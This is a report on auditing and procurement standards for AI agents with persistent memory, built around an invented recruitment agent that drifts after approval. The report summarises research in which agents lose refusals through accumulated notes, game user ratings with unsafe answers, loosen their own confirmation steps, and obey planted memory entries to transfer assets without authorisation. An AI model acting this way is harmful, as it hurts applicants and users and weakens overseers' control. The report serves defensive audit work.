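# What procurement and audit standards should require of autonomous AI agents with persistent memory

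## What is an agent with persistent memory, and what do procurement and audit standards do?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that act on other systems. It might search a database, send an email or move a job applicant's file from one folder to another. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is information stored during one task that the agent can use in later ones. Organisations that buy such software rely on standards, audits and contracts to judge whether it is fit for use. These are mostly designed for software that changes only when somebody releases a new version. The behaviour of an agent with persistent memory can change without a new release, because it depends partly on information the agent has stored since the sale.

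Definitions of "agent" vary in breadth. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary, covers any automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its objectives, which would include a thermostat. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, limits the term to AI systems that use language models to meet a goal. EU law does not define it. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) interpret the omission as deliberate, because an agent already meets every element of the AI Act's definition of an "AI system", including the clause on systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". They distinguish agents by their ability to plan, call outside tools, take intermediate steps without a person approving each one, change the state of other systems,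 and adjust to feedback.

### An invented recruitment agent

Suppose a company buys an agent to screen job applications (the example and its figures are invented). The agent handles 400 applications a month, 200 from each of two groups of applicants, and stores notes on what hiring managers liked. When the company tests and accepts it in January, the agent shortlists 40 people (20%) from each group. By June, the agent has written 900 memory entries, and the vendor has released no new software. The agent still shortlists 40 people from the first group, but only 24 (12%) from the second.

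Even if the agent treated the groups alike, a gap of 16 or more people in either direction would occur by chance in about three months out of a hundred. The June applicants may also have differed from January's, or managers may have rewritten the job descriptions. The company still has good reason to investigate whether the memory caused the gap, which entries caused it, and who should have noticed.

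Agents of roughly this kind are already in use. In the Stack Overflow podcast interview *Inside LinkedIn's cognitive memory agent for agentic personalization* (2026), LinkedIn researcher Praveen Bodigutla describes the memory behind the company's hiring assistant. As recruiters work, they express preferences about location, seniority, skills and particular candidates, which the system carries over to similar roles. It can also pool these preferences among recruiters at the same company, so that a newcomer starts with a picture of how colleagues hire. LinkedIn keeps human validation in the workflow, according to InfoQ's *Designing Memory for AI Agents* (2026).

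The skew in the invented case is hypothetical, but research on hiring makes it plausible. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), recruitment agency staff described customers who did not want new graduates or candidates close to retirement, and company representatives admitted to the mistake of hiring people who resembled the existing team. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) shows that once such a preference influences the recruiter's understanding of the vacancy, it affects every later assessment of a candidate, and none of the three bias safeguards that the paper examines prevents this. An agent with persistent memory can carry the preference over to later vacancies, and *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) studies this kind of build-up.

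### One cycle of memory

A language model on its own has no memory, as the AEPD points out, so developers add one as a separate component. In the recruitment agent a single cycle could run like this:

1. **Observe.** In February a hiring manager rejects four of the agent's candidates for an analyst post and praises a fifth, who has never been out of work.
2. **Write.** The agent stores a sentence: for analyst roles, this manager prefers continuous employment.
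3. **Retrieve.** In May a different manager opens a similar vacancy. The memory software finds the February sentence, because it resembles the new task, and adds it to the text that the model receives.
4. **Act.** The model ranks the new candidates with that sentence in front of it, and people with career breaks drop down the list.

If career breaks are more common in the second group, the shortlist is biased against that group, even though the entry mentions neither group and nobody has changed the model or the code.

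*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, places these four steps in a longer cycle. Between writing and retrieving, it adds validation, which checks whether an entry should be put into use, and a step that organises the entries. After the action come updating, forgetting, auditing and rollback. Rollback means returning an agent to an earlier snapshot (a saved copy of everything that shapes its behaviour) and finding the actions that depended on the discarded material. Researchers have studied some of these steps far more than others. Of the 435 works coded in the survey, 269 touch on retrieval and 200 on writing, compared with 87 on validation, 88 on auditing and 27 on rollback. These counts measure research attention, so a commercial product may do better or worse at any of these steps.

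Ding and colleagues also consider the objection that the neglect may be sensible, since much of what agents store is disposable and a user can overwrite a wrong preference without any mechanism for reversing it. They answer that where an agent keeps state that has consequences, leaving it ungoverned is a choice that needs defending. The recruitment agent easily meets this condition because its shortlist determines who gets an interview.

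### What an agent stores

Most accounts of agent memory borrow their categories from psychology: episodic memory for events, semantic memory for facts, and procedural memory for how to do things. Ding and colleagues treat preferences as a separate kind, because a preference works as a standing instruction, while a fact is only one consideration in a decision. They also count permissions, which few people would call memories, but which persist and affect what the agent does next.

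| Kind of stored state | What the recruitment agent might hold |
|---|---|
| Past events | On 3 February a manager rejected four analyst candidates |
| Facts | The analyst team works with two programming languages |
| Preferences | This manager prefers continuous employment |
| Learned procedures | Check employment dates first, then skills |
| Permissions | May mark an application "rejected" without asking a recruiter |

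Errors in some rows do more harm than errors in others. Other facts in the model's context can offset a wrong fact, but the agent carries out a wrong procedure repeatedly. A permission that should have lapsed lets the agent take steps that nobody now authorises. Yet Ding and colleagues observe that many systems keep events, facts and procedures as text in one store, distinguished only by a tag. A vendor may therefore be unable to give an auditor a list of everything that can trigger an action.

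### How an agent alters itself

Self-modification is an agent's changing of what governs its own later behaviour: its memory, instructions, skills, tools or model weights. (Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model turns input into output.) *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) gives a formal version. An agent system Π has four parts: an architecture Γ, which sets the order in which its components run; one or more models ψ; a context C, made up of instructions and memory; and a set of tools W. After a task, an update rule *f* takes the system, the record τ of what it did and the feedback *r*, and produces a new system:

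*f*(Π, τ, *r*) = Π′

Applying the rule over many tasks produces a sequence Π₀, Π₁, Π₂ and so on. If each memory entry counts as one update, the company in the example approved Π₀ but was using Π₉₀₀ by June. Only C had changed, while the architecture, models and tools stayed the same.

The survey uses "self-evolving" only for agents that change explicitly to improve and that can, to some degree, start learning on their own. That definition is too narrow for an audit, because the February entry affects the May shortlist whether or not anyone designed it as learning.

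The smallest change an agent can make to itself is adding a memory entry. Editing an instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of every task, is a larger change. The AEPD describes agents that refine their own instructions by reflecting on past interactions, and one such edit can affect every application at once. Some agents also write new tools or skills, usually short programs that they can call later. The largest change is to the model's weights, which an agent can adjust using training examples generated from its own work.

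Only the last of these changes the model. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), which divides an agent into prompt, memory and weights, describes agents that develop entirely through feedback in ordinary language while their weights stay frozen. For the same reason, the AEPD warns that talk of an agent "learning" misleads people into thinking that somebody is retraining the model. Buyers can make the opposite mistake and assume that an agent has not changed because its model has not. A vendor's promise that the model has not changed since January may be true, but it does not cover the 900 entries.

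### Why approving a version is not enough

In ordinary assurance, the buyer tests a fixed version of a system, records the results and signs. Later changes go through change control, the process by which people propose, test, approve and record changes and, if need be, reverse them. This works as long as the system in use is the one that was approved. It works for an agent that resets after every task, because a tester who has checked its instructions and its access to tools has checked most of what matters. But if an agent has persistent memory, tests run in January apply to the agent with the memory it had then, which was probably close to empty.

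Ordinary software also depends on data that changes daily, and auditors cope with it, but the program fixes what each piece of data can do. In a payroll program, a new salary figure alters a payment and nothing else, so nobody approves the program again each month. An entry in an agent's memory is text that the model interprets, and it can change which candidates the agent looks for, in what order, and what test it applies.

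According to the AEPD, audits, regression tests (repeats of earlier tests, to check that nothing has broken) and regulatory validation become fragile when the same input can lead, over time, to very different sequences of actions. It attributes this to systems whose operators lack strict control over information sources, software versions, memory and the like, not to anything inherent in agents. That seems right but incomplete. The company could keep its approval intact by freezing the memory in January, but it would lose the feature it paid for.

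If the company does not freeze the agent, it can still keep an approved baseline, which is a record of the configuration, memory state and test results on which it accepted the agent. It can then measure behavioural drift, a lasting shift in what the agent does, against that record. Without a baseline, the company in June has only two percentages and cannot rerun January's agent on June's applicants.

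### Controls and audit evidence

A control is a measure an organisation uses to keep a risk within limits. Examples include a rule that a recruiter must confirm every rejection and a filter that stops the agent from storing an applicant's age. Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to conclude whether a control exists and works. It includes documents, system logs, test results, interviews and the auditor's own observations. A written policy is weak evidence that recruiters confirm rejections, much weaker than six months of dated confirmations, each with a name.

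The AEPD distinguishes the memory an agent works from and the logs that record what the system did. An auditor needs both, because the agent's memory is poor evidence of what it used to contain. LinkedIn's system, for example, runs a regular job that merges entries and removes duplicated, stale and conflicting ones, as Bodigutla told Stack Overflow. This cleanup is good engineering, but it means that the memory store in June no longer shows what the agent held in April. LinkedIn's designers partly address this by attaching citations that link each inferred preference to the recruiter's actions behind it. These citations are a form of provenance, the record of where a memory entry came from, when it was written, by whom, and how it has been altered since.

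### Four instruments

**ISO/IEC 42001**, published in 2023 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. An independent body audits the organisation and issues a certificate if it meets the requirements. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI within a stated scope, so a vendor can hold one even if nobody has tested its recruitment agent on any job applications.

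**The NIST AI Risk Management Framework** is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify compliance with it, but a buyer can write parts of it into a contract. NIST launched a separate effort on agents with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the effort began in February 2026 and has three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

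**SOC 2** is an attestation in which an independent accountant gives a formal opinion on a company's description of its system and controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which always include security and may also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Software vendors commission SOC 2 reports to show customers, who would otherwise each have to send their own auditors.

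**The EU AI Act** is a law, and regulators can enforce it with fines. It divides duties mainly between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. Nannini and colleagues class agents that screen and rank applicants as high-risk, the permitted category with the heaviest duties. The details of classification are not yet final; the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May. The high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 settled that date, which was still provisional when the consultancy Management Solutions gave it in *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

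The division between provider and deployer is clear enough on the day of the sale. The 900 entries are harder to assign to either one, because the provider's software wrote them from remarks by the deployer's managers.

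## How much can memory change an agent's behaviour after approval?

In one laboratory test, notes from ordinary work nearly halved the rate at which an agent refused harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B a standard set of software bugs to fix. Over three rounds, the agent wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code with and without the notes. With the notes, and no change to the model's weights, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% of requests, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

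Nobody had planted anything in the notes. The comparison alone cannot show how much of the change came from what the notes contained and how much came from giving the model more text. Either way, a buyer whose recruitment agent refused in January to filter applicants by age cannot assume that it still refuses in June.

### A preference that becomes a default

When a user leaves something unsaid, an agent has to fill the gap, and using a stored preference is an easy way to do so. This is how one manager's February preference for continuous employment affected another manager's vacancy in May.

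Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured how readily an agent applies one user's conventions to another user's tasks. They tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as an agent that answers questions from hospital databases and stores its past solutions, and as a workplace chat assistant that sees the whole shared history. They wrote 34 conventions, each harmless for the user who introduced it, such as taking "last year" to mean the past twelve months. They then gave the agent related tasks from other users, using only tasks that it got right without the convention in memory.

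With the convention in memory, the result changed in 60% and 71% of runs on the two hospital datasets, and in 57% on the chat dataset. On one of the hospital datasets, almost every failure was a wrong answer stated confidently, with no error message to alert the later user. The rates are high partly because the researchers wrote the conventions to cause errors and matched them to related tasks. They measure how often an agent misapplies a relevant convention once it is in memory, but not how often such conventions arise.

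Permissions can loosen in a similar way. Ding and colleagues cite research on routine interactions that gradually weaken an agent's confirmation steps, so that it does more without asking. A recruiter who approves forty rejections in a row might unintentionally teach the agent to stop asking for confirmation.

### A summary that outlives the facts

Suppose the agent noted in February that the analyst team uses two programming languages. In April the team drops one, and the next job description mentions only the other. The memory software may still retrieve the old note, because it closely matches the task and nothing marks it as expired. The model then receives both the old note and the new job description, and may rank candidates using the outdated requirements.

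The evidence for this mechanism is thinner than for the others. Ding and colleagues report on a benchmark that changes an agent's environment step by step. Agents averaged well under 40% at keeping their memory consistent with those changes. They also describe a study of long-term memory in which agents often had the right fact available but still answered wrongly, and finding the fact was not their main difficulty. A log entry showing that the new job description reached the model is therefore weak evidence that the model followed it.

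An expiry date on every entry would help, but the same period would not suit them all. In another benchmark in the survey, users' attributes, habits and preferences change at different speeds, often because of outside events. A team's location might stay correct for years, while a manager's priorities for one vacancy could be out of date in a fortnight.

### A procedure replayed where it no longer fits

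Agents also reuse methods that worked before. In one of Shao and colleagues' hand-made cases, an agent wrote a tool for finding personal details such as names and phone numbers in customer records. Later it used the same tool on medical records. The tool worked as written, but it left in ages and postcodes, which somebody could use to identify the patients.

To measure this more systematically, the researchers built 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but carried a possible security risk. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. Sometimes the tool was vulnerable. In other cases the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks, which a reviewer who inspected only the tools would have missed.

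A habit of pleasing people can spread in the same way. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the ratings they had earned, and tested seven models on them. None of the models acted unsafely without the histories, but the average unsafe rate with them was 71.8%. When a user had been shot, one medical agent offered reassurance and suggested breathing deeply. *TAME* (2026), a follow-up on how memory evolves in use, traces such failures to updating memory by task success, which favours shortcuts that score well even when they are untrustworthy. If the recruitment agent counts a manager's approval as success, choosing candidates who resemble the existing team will look like good practice.

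The change can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job of 100 rounds, Shao and colleagues tested an agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady, then collapsed at round 60. Shortly before the collapse, according to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Ten queries are a coarse measure, but the case shows that drift can happen too suddenly for an occasional review to catch it early.

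*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) followed up with a larger test of 108 questions and 83 workflow cases. Each ran for three rounds, with the agent's responses added to its memory after each round. The stored workflows looked like routine successes but contained errors, such as sharing a document without checking it. GPT-4o took the risky course in 81.9% of workflow cases in the first round and 91.6% in the third. On the questions, the rate rose from 88.9% to 91.7%.

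Most of the failure was present from the first round because the researchers had filled the memories with misleading material before the test began. Later rounds added about ten percentage points to the failure rate on workflows and three on questions. Simulated users who rewarded shortcuts raised the rate further for some models, with DeepSeek-V3.2 going from 73.5% to 94% on workflows. Because the misleading material was planted, *MemEvoBench* is good evidence that models follow bad memories but weaker evidence that memories go bad by themselves.

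### Consolidation that loses a condition

Many memory systems consolidate their entries, meaning a model rewrites them into fewer, more general ones. The February entry applies to one manager and one kind of role, but after a few rewrites it might become "managers prefer continuous employment", even though nobody told the agent that.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied how repeatedly rewriting a model's memory affects its performance, even when the underlying experience is sound. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 received the correct solutions to 19 abstract puzzles that it had already solved without memory, and rewrote its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved about 53% of the same puzzles. When it consolidated all the solutions in a single pass instead, it still solved all 19.

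Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved inflates the initial success rate. On a wider set of 33, a single attempt without memory succeeded only 58.5% of the time on average. With consolidated memory, the average was 55.1% after the first round and 38.5% after the tenth. The fall between those two rounds is the more convincing result because both figures come from the same puzzles with memory switched on.

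The researchers also gave newer models full control over their own memory and let them work through 400 steps:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Peak with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four agents improved and then declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its score without memory. An acceptance test run near the peak would have measured each agent at its best and missed the later decline.

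Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The model groups experiences that do not belong together, drops the conditions under which a lesson holds, and draws rules that are too narrow when its experiences are all alike. The order of events matters too. On a set of simulated household tasks, memories updated batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than memories built from the same material all at once. Two customers with the same product and similar histories could have agents that behave differently, and a vendor's test of one customer's installation would reveal little about another's.

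The most worrying memory to lose is a restriction. Suppose that in January the company told the agent not to count parental leave as a career break, and the agent stored this as a memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of threats, warns that entries about safety can become diluted, overwritten or harder to retrieve as entries about performance pile up. Once such an entry is gone, later versions of the memory hold no record of the restriction. This explanation is plausible, but there are still few direct tests of it, and the survey infers it mainly from the kind of decline that Shao and colleagues measured.

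One remedy is to keep the raw records and consolidate them only when there is a reason to. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to consolidate, the agents mostly kept the raw records and were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate every time.

### An entry planted by an outsider

The recruitment agent reads CVs from hundreds of strangers, each with an interest in the result. If text from a CV enters the agent's memory, the applicant who wrote it may influence decisions about other people. In a paper for the Financial Cryptography 2026 conference, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues tested ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency and similar assets. They found that malicious material in an agent's stored history led the agent to transfer assets without authorisation.

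Ding and colleagues note that an entry an outsider plants in an agent's persistent memory can take effect long after the outsider's session has ended, when a check of the current request would find nothing wrong. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* adds that the agent's own behaviour comes to match the planted entry, which makes the entry look normal. A filter that compares new entries with recent ones would then become less useful the longer the problem lasted.

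An obvious defence is to tell the model to be suspicious of its memory. The best-known figure for this comes from *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, a 2026 conference talk by Argha, an engineer at the software company Arcade.dev. Argha reports that in controlled testing, one class of contamination fell from 88.8% to 33.3% when warnings attached to stored context told the agent that another agent had written it and that it might be stale. The talk's abstract names no model, sample size or test design, so readers cannot judge how reliable the percentages are. It acknowledges that some classes of attack remain unmitigated. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* (2026) calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary", which is fair if the figures hold.

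Experiments with published designs also found that warnings only partly help. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the 40 cases with histories of ratings, a similar instruction cut the unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Xie and colleagues gave their agents both safety guidelines and a tool for correcting memories. On the questions, this cut Qwen3-235B's unsafe answers in the first round from 76.9% to 20.4%. On the workflows, it barely helped some models. Llama-3.3-70B's unsafe rate in the third round was about 90% with or without it. A vendor who cites an instruction in the prompt as its answer to memory safety is describing a partial measure whose effect varies greatly with the model and the task.

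### Spread through shared memory

All of these problems get worse when several users or agents share one memory store. The February preference affects only one manager's vacancies if the memory is private, but it can influence the whole company's if the memory is pooled, as LinkedIn's is.

Yang and colleagues tried to stop the spread by having a model rewrite each interaction before storage to remove anything specific to the original user. The contamination rate fell from 57% to 6% in the chat setting, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% in the hospital settings. The agent there had also stored the code of its earlier solutions, and that code still applied the convention after the sentence describing it was removed. Deleting the February entry may likewise leave behind a screening procedure that the agent built on it.

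Other results in Ding and colleagues' survey support the same conclusion. In one, biased evaluations in stored records passed to later agents that used the same memory, and the researchers found no safe level of contamination. In another, harmful content spread more readily among agents with a shared memory than among agents with separate ones. An audit of one agent at a time could pass every agent in such a group and miss bias or harmful content spreading through the shared memory.

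### Six properties of a stored item

These failures have something in common. The agent keeps the content of an entry and loses, or never records, the facts that would show whether it should still use it. Ding and colleagues reduce those facts to six properties of any stored item. Applied to the February entry, they look like this:

| Property | What it asks | The February entry |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits this item to influence an action? | A manager's remarks; nobody approved a screening criterion |
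| Scope | Which users, tasks and periods does it cover? | One manager's analyst roles, yet the agent used it for another manager |
| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace, expire or lock it? | It has no expiry date |
| Provenance | What source, time and changes produced it? | Four rejections and one compliment, if the agent kept the link |
| Recoverability | Can someone undo what followed from it? | Only with a list of the shortlists it affected |
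| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | The agent stored a preference and used it as a rule |

The properties overlap, as the survey acknowledges. Provenance helps to establish authority, and an item that can trigger an action needs stronger guarantees than one that only informs. The properties are still useful because accuracy tests miss most of them. For example, a system can score highest on a benchmark for following users' preferences and still give users no way to withdraw a preference.

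Research has covered the six unevenly. Of the 435 works in the survey, 160 deal with mutability and 153 with provenance, but only 72 with authority. Coverage of the memory cycle is also uneven, with far more works on retrieval and writing than on rollback. None of the works reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what it costs, so a buyer who asks a vendor for these figures is asking for something the surveyed research does not provide.

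The counts seem reliable enough for a finding of this size. Most of the search rounds looked specifically for work on governance and recovery, so any selection bias should have made the gap look smaller. A second coder labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels, and agreement was 0.82 on the steps of the cycle and 0.74 on the properties. The gap is narrowing. Works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% of the sample in 2023 to 46% in 2026, though rollback alone stayed below 10%.

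### What memory gains, and which changes a buyer wants

A company could avoid most of these problems by wiping the agent's memory every night, but the agent would perform worse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, memory at its best doubled GLM 5.2's accuracy and raised Claude Sonnet 5's by 18 points. On a set of tasks involving everyday apps, giving models the plain records of earlier work raised one model's score from 66% to 73% and a smaller model's from 14% to 23%. These gains explain why customers want memory, but they do not show that an agent is still safe. For this reason, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats evidence of capability separately from evidence of safety.

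Some drift is also what the company hoped for. If the analyst team changes its programming language, the agent ought to rank candidates differently in June. Yang and colleagues allow for this by counting a carried-over convention as contamination only when it harms the later user's task. The right answer was known in advance in their experiments, but in recruitment somebody has to decide whether a changed ranking reflects the vacancy or an old prejudice, because even a precise measure of drift shows only that the ranking has changed.

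### From laboratory rates to agents in use

Buyers would most like to know how much deployed agents drift over months of normal work. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) appears to provide that figure. Its Agent Stability Index combines twelve measures, including answer consistency and tool choice, into a score from 0 to 1, and signals drift when the score stays below 0.75 for three successive windows of 50 interactions. The paper reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and that drifting systems had a success rate of 50.6%, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

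These numbers come from a simulation of 847 workflows, for which Rath generated the correct answers synthetically. The paper's limitations section mentions financial services data and 18-month observation windows, which suggests that Rath observed real systems, but the methods describe only simulated ones. The twelve measures may be a useful checklist, but the 0.75 threshold is not based on any measurements, and a contract should not treat it as if it were. In the simulation, periodic memory consolidation cut drift by about half, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who ran actual models, found that repeated consolidation caused the decline.

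The experiments with real models have a different limitation. The share of an agent's decisions that a bad entry spoils depends on three quantities:

share spoiled = *r* × *f* × (1 − *c*)

Here *r* is the share of decisions in which the agent retrieves a bad entry, *f* is the share of those in which it follows the entry to a wrong result, and *c* is the share of wrong results that a person catches. The laboratory studies mostly estimate *f*, because the researchers supply the bad entries themselves and no human reviewer steps in. None of these studies measures *r* in a deployed system, where it might be tiny or large. Incident reports can't be used to estimate it either, because they count failures and leave out the decisions that went well.

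Even so, an estimate of *f* can help test an explanation. In June the recruitment agent shortlisted 16 fewer people from the second group than in January. Suppose that retrieving a bad entry keeps a candidate off the shortlist 60% of the time, roughly the rate in Yang and colleagues' tests, and that nobody corrects the result. The agent must have retrieved such an entry for about 27 of the 40 people it would otherwise have shortlisted. A single preference about analyst roles is very unlikely to have affected that many. Either several entries had the same effect, or something other than memory also changed.

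## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework ask when an agent changes itself?

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST AI Risk Management Framework mentions agent memory. Both leave each organisation to decide what it measures and how often. A company could therefore follow both and miss the June gap, which a monthly comparison of shortlisting rates between groups could have found.

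### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation's management system, not the agent. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text unchanged. Under clause 4.3, the organisation itself sets the system's boundaries, so the recruitment vendor's certificate might cover product development but not the support team that looks after customers' memory stores. The standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that supply it, so the vendor and its customer could each hold a certificate.

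The European edition, which iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, keeps the 2023 wording. It is separate from the standards that European bodies are still drafting to support the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, sets the audit cycle, and ISO/IEC 42006 supplements it for AI. In an initial audit, the auditor first reviews the documents and the organisation's readiness, then examines whether the system works in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year and a full recertification before it expires. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system. Between visits, the organisation runs its own internal audits and management reviews at intervals it chooses. At its present rate, the recruitment agent would write about 2,000 memory entries between annual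 visits.

The statement of applicability is usually the most informative document for a buyer. It lists the controls the organisation considers necessary, with reasons for what it has included and left out. Annex A of the standard provides 38 reference controls for comparison. None is compulsory, but the organisation must explain any it excludes and add its own controls for risks that Annex A does not cover.

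Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 gives guidance on carrying out each control. Organisations must consider this guidance but need not record which parts they rejected or why. Several measures that would help with a self-modifying agent, including monitoring for drift and a rollback plan, appear only in this annex. Two vendors can therefore list the same monitoring control as "applied" when only one checks for drift.

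### Planned and unintended changes

Clause 6.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, "Planning of changes", covers changes to the management system, such as a new approval procedure or a different owner for the risk register. An agent could rewrite its memory every day without triggering it. Some guides wrongly present the clause as the rule for changes to AI. ISO Docs' *ISO 42001 Clause 6.3 AI Planning of Changes*, for example, describes it as planning for changes "within AI systems".

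Clause 8.1 is more useful because it requires the organisation to control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, and reduce any harm where necessary. An auditor could read it narrowly, as a rule about changes in how people work, because ISO uses the same sentence in its other management standards and here it follows several paragraphs about the organisation's processes. For the recruitment company, it makes more sense to read the clause as also covering changes to the agent, because the agent is part of the screening process.

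Even on the broader reading, a memory entry is hard to classify. The vendor planned for the agent to store preferences, but nobody planned for it to use one manager's preference as a criterion for another manager's vacancy. The company could reasonably treat writing the entry as planned and its effect as unintended. It would then have to review the consequences, but staff can only review changes they have noticed, and clause 8.1 includes no method for finding them.

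The same clause requires the organisation to control externally supplied products and services that are relevant to its management system. The company cannot exclude the agent's memory from its management system merely because the vendor hosts it.

### When to assess the agent again

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment and an impact assessment. The risk assessment covers what could go wrong for the organisation, individuals and society, and how likely it is. The impact assessment covers in more detail what the system's use and foreseeable misuse could do to people and society. In the recruitment agent's impact assessment, the company would consider what happens to applicants with career breaks.

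The risk assessment and the impact assessment have slightly different triggers. Under clause 8.2, the organisation repeats its risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed or occur". Under clause 8.4, it repeats the impact assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed to occur". Nobody proposed the changes in the agent's memory, so on a literal reading they can trigger a new risk assessment but not a new impact assessment.

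This may be accidental, and a careful company can easily avoid the problem. Control A.5.4 covers effects on individuals throughout the system's life cycle, and Annex B suggests reassessing when the sensitivity of the data changes significantly. The company could decide that an agent meets that test once it begins storing notes on career breaks. But a company that did only what clause 8.4 literally requires could wait for its next scheduled assessment.

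The standard also does not define "significant". None of the 900 entries would look significant alone, and no clause requires anyone to assess their combined effect. If the company reassesses the agent every January and treats only software releases as significant changes, it can defend that procedure even though the entries would not trigger a reassessment before the following January.

Once an assessment has found a problem, Clause 8.3 requires the organisation to treat new risks and revise any treatment that is not working. Suppose that in January the company relied on recruiters to review every shortlist. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist cannot notice the qualified people missing from it. The June figures would justify replacing that safeguard, but only after someone had calculated them.

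### Monitoring, logs and data

Control A.6.2.6 requires the organisation to define how it will operate the AI system, including how it will monitor the system and its performance. The guidance in Annex B describes two ways performance can change. One is continuous learning, where data from live use further trains the model. The other is drift in the incoming data, and the guidance suggests that monitoring can show when this drift means the model needs retraining.

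An agent with persistent memory fits neither description well. Its model has not changed, and the applications it receives may be largely the same as before. Retraining the model would leave all 900 memory entries in place. The standard's introduction says that systems that learn continuously "change their behaviour during use" and need special consideration. A reasonable auditor would apply that concern to memory, but the detailed guidance assumes that learning happens in the model.

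The choice of performance measure matters even more. If the company tracked only the total number of people shortlisted, it would see a fall from 80 in January to 64 in June, out of 400 applications each time. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven, so the fall might not prompt an investigation. The company would see the gap clearly only if it counted the two groups separately. Managers' satisfaction would be an even worse measure, because it could rise as the agent learned to repeat their preferences.

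Event logs have a similar weakness. Under control A.6.2.8, the organisation decides when to keep logs, but must keep them at least while the system is in use. Annex B suggests recording the time of use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the intended range. Every shortlist in June could fall within that range. The guidance does not mention recording which memory entries the agent retrieved, which an investigator would need.

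Control A.7.5, on data provenance, fits memory best. It calls for a documented process for recording where data came from, throughout the lives of both the data and the AI system. The guidance extends provenance to the updating and "abstraction" of data, which fairly describes an agent rewriting several entries into one general rule. Control A.7.4 adds quality requirements for data used to operate a system as well as to develop it. These controls give an auditor good grounds to ask where the February entry came from and whether it was fit to use.

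An organisation may still decide that "data" means only the CVs and job descriptions it supplies, not the notes the agent writes. Its provenance process could then cover those documents thoroughly but none of the 900 entries.

Control A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users of the system about incidents. The users here are recruiters and hiring managers, not rejected applicants, although the guidance encourages organisations to understand their duties to notify other interested parties. Control A.8.3 requires a way for interested parties to report harm, and Annex B gives unfairness as an example. An applicant with a career break could make such a report, but someone who sees only their own rejection has little reason to suspect a pattern.

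Control A.10.3 requires a process for keeping products bought from suppliers in line with the organisation's own approach to responsible AI. Under the guidance, the customer should require corrective action when a supplier's system does not perform as intended. Control A.10.2 requires the organisation to allocate responsibilities among everyone involved. That would be the natural place to decide who is responsible for the agent's memory entries, but the standard does not assign this responsibility by default.

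### The NIST framework

The framework has four functions. **Govern** covers policies, roles and accountability, and supports the other three. **Map** covers setting out what a system is for, whom it affects and what it consists of. **Measure** covers testing and tracking, and **Manage** covers deciding which risks to treat and how to respond when something goes wrong. The functions divide into 72 subcategories, each describing a result to achieve. NIST does not intend them as a checklist or a fixed sequence.

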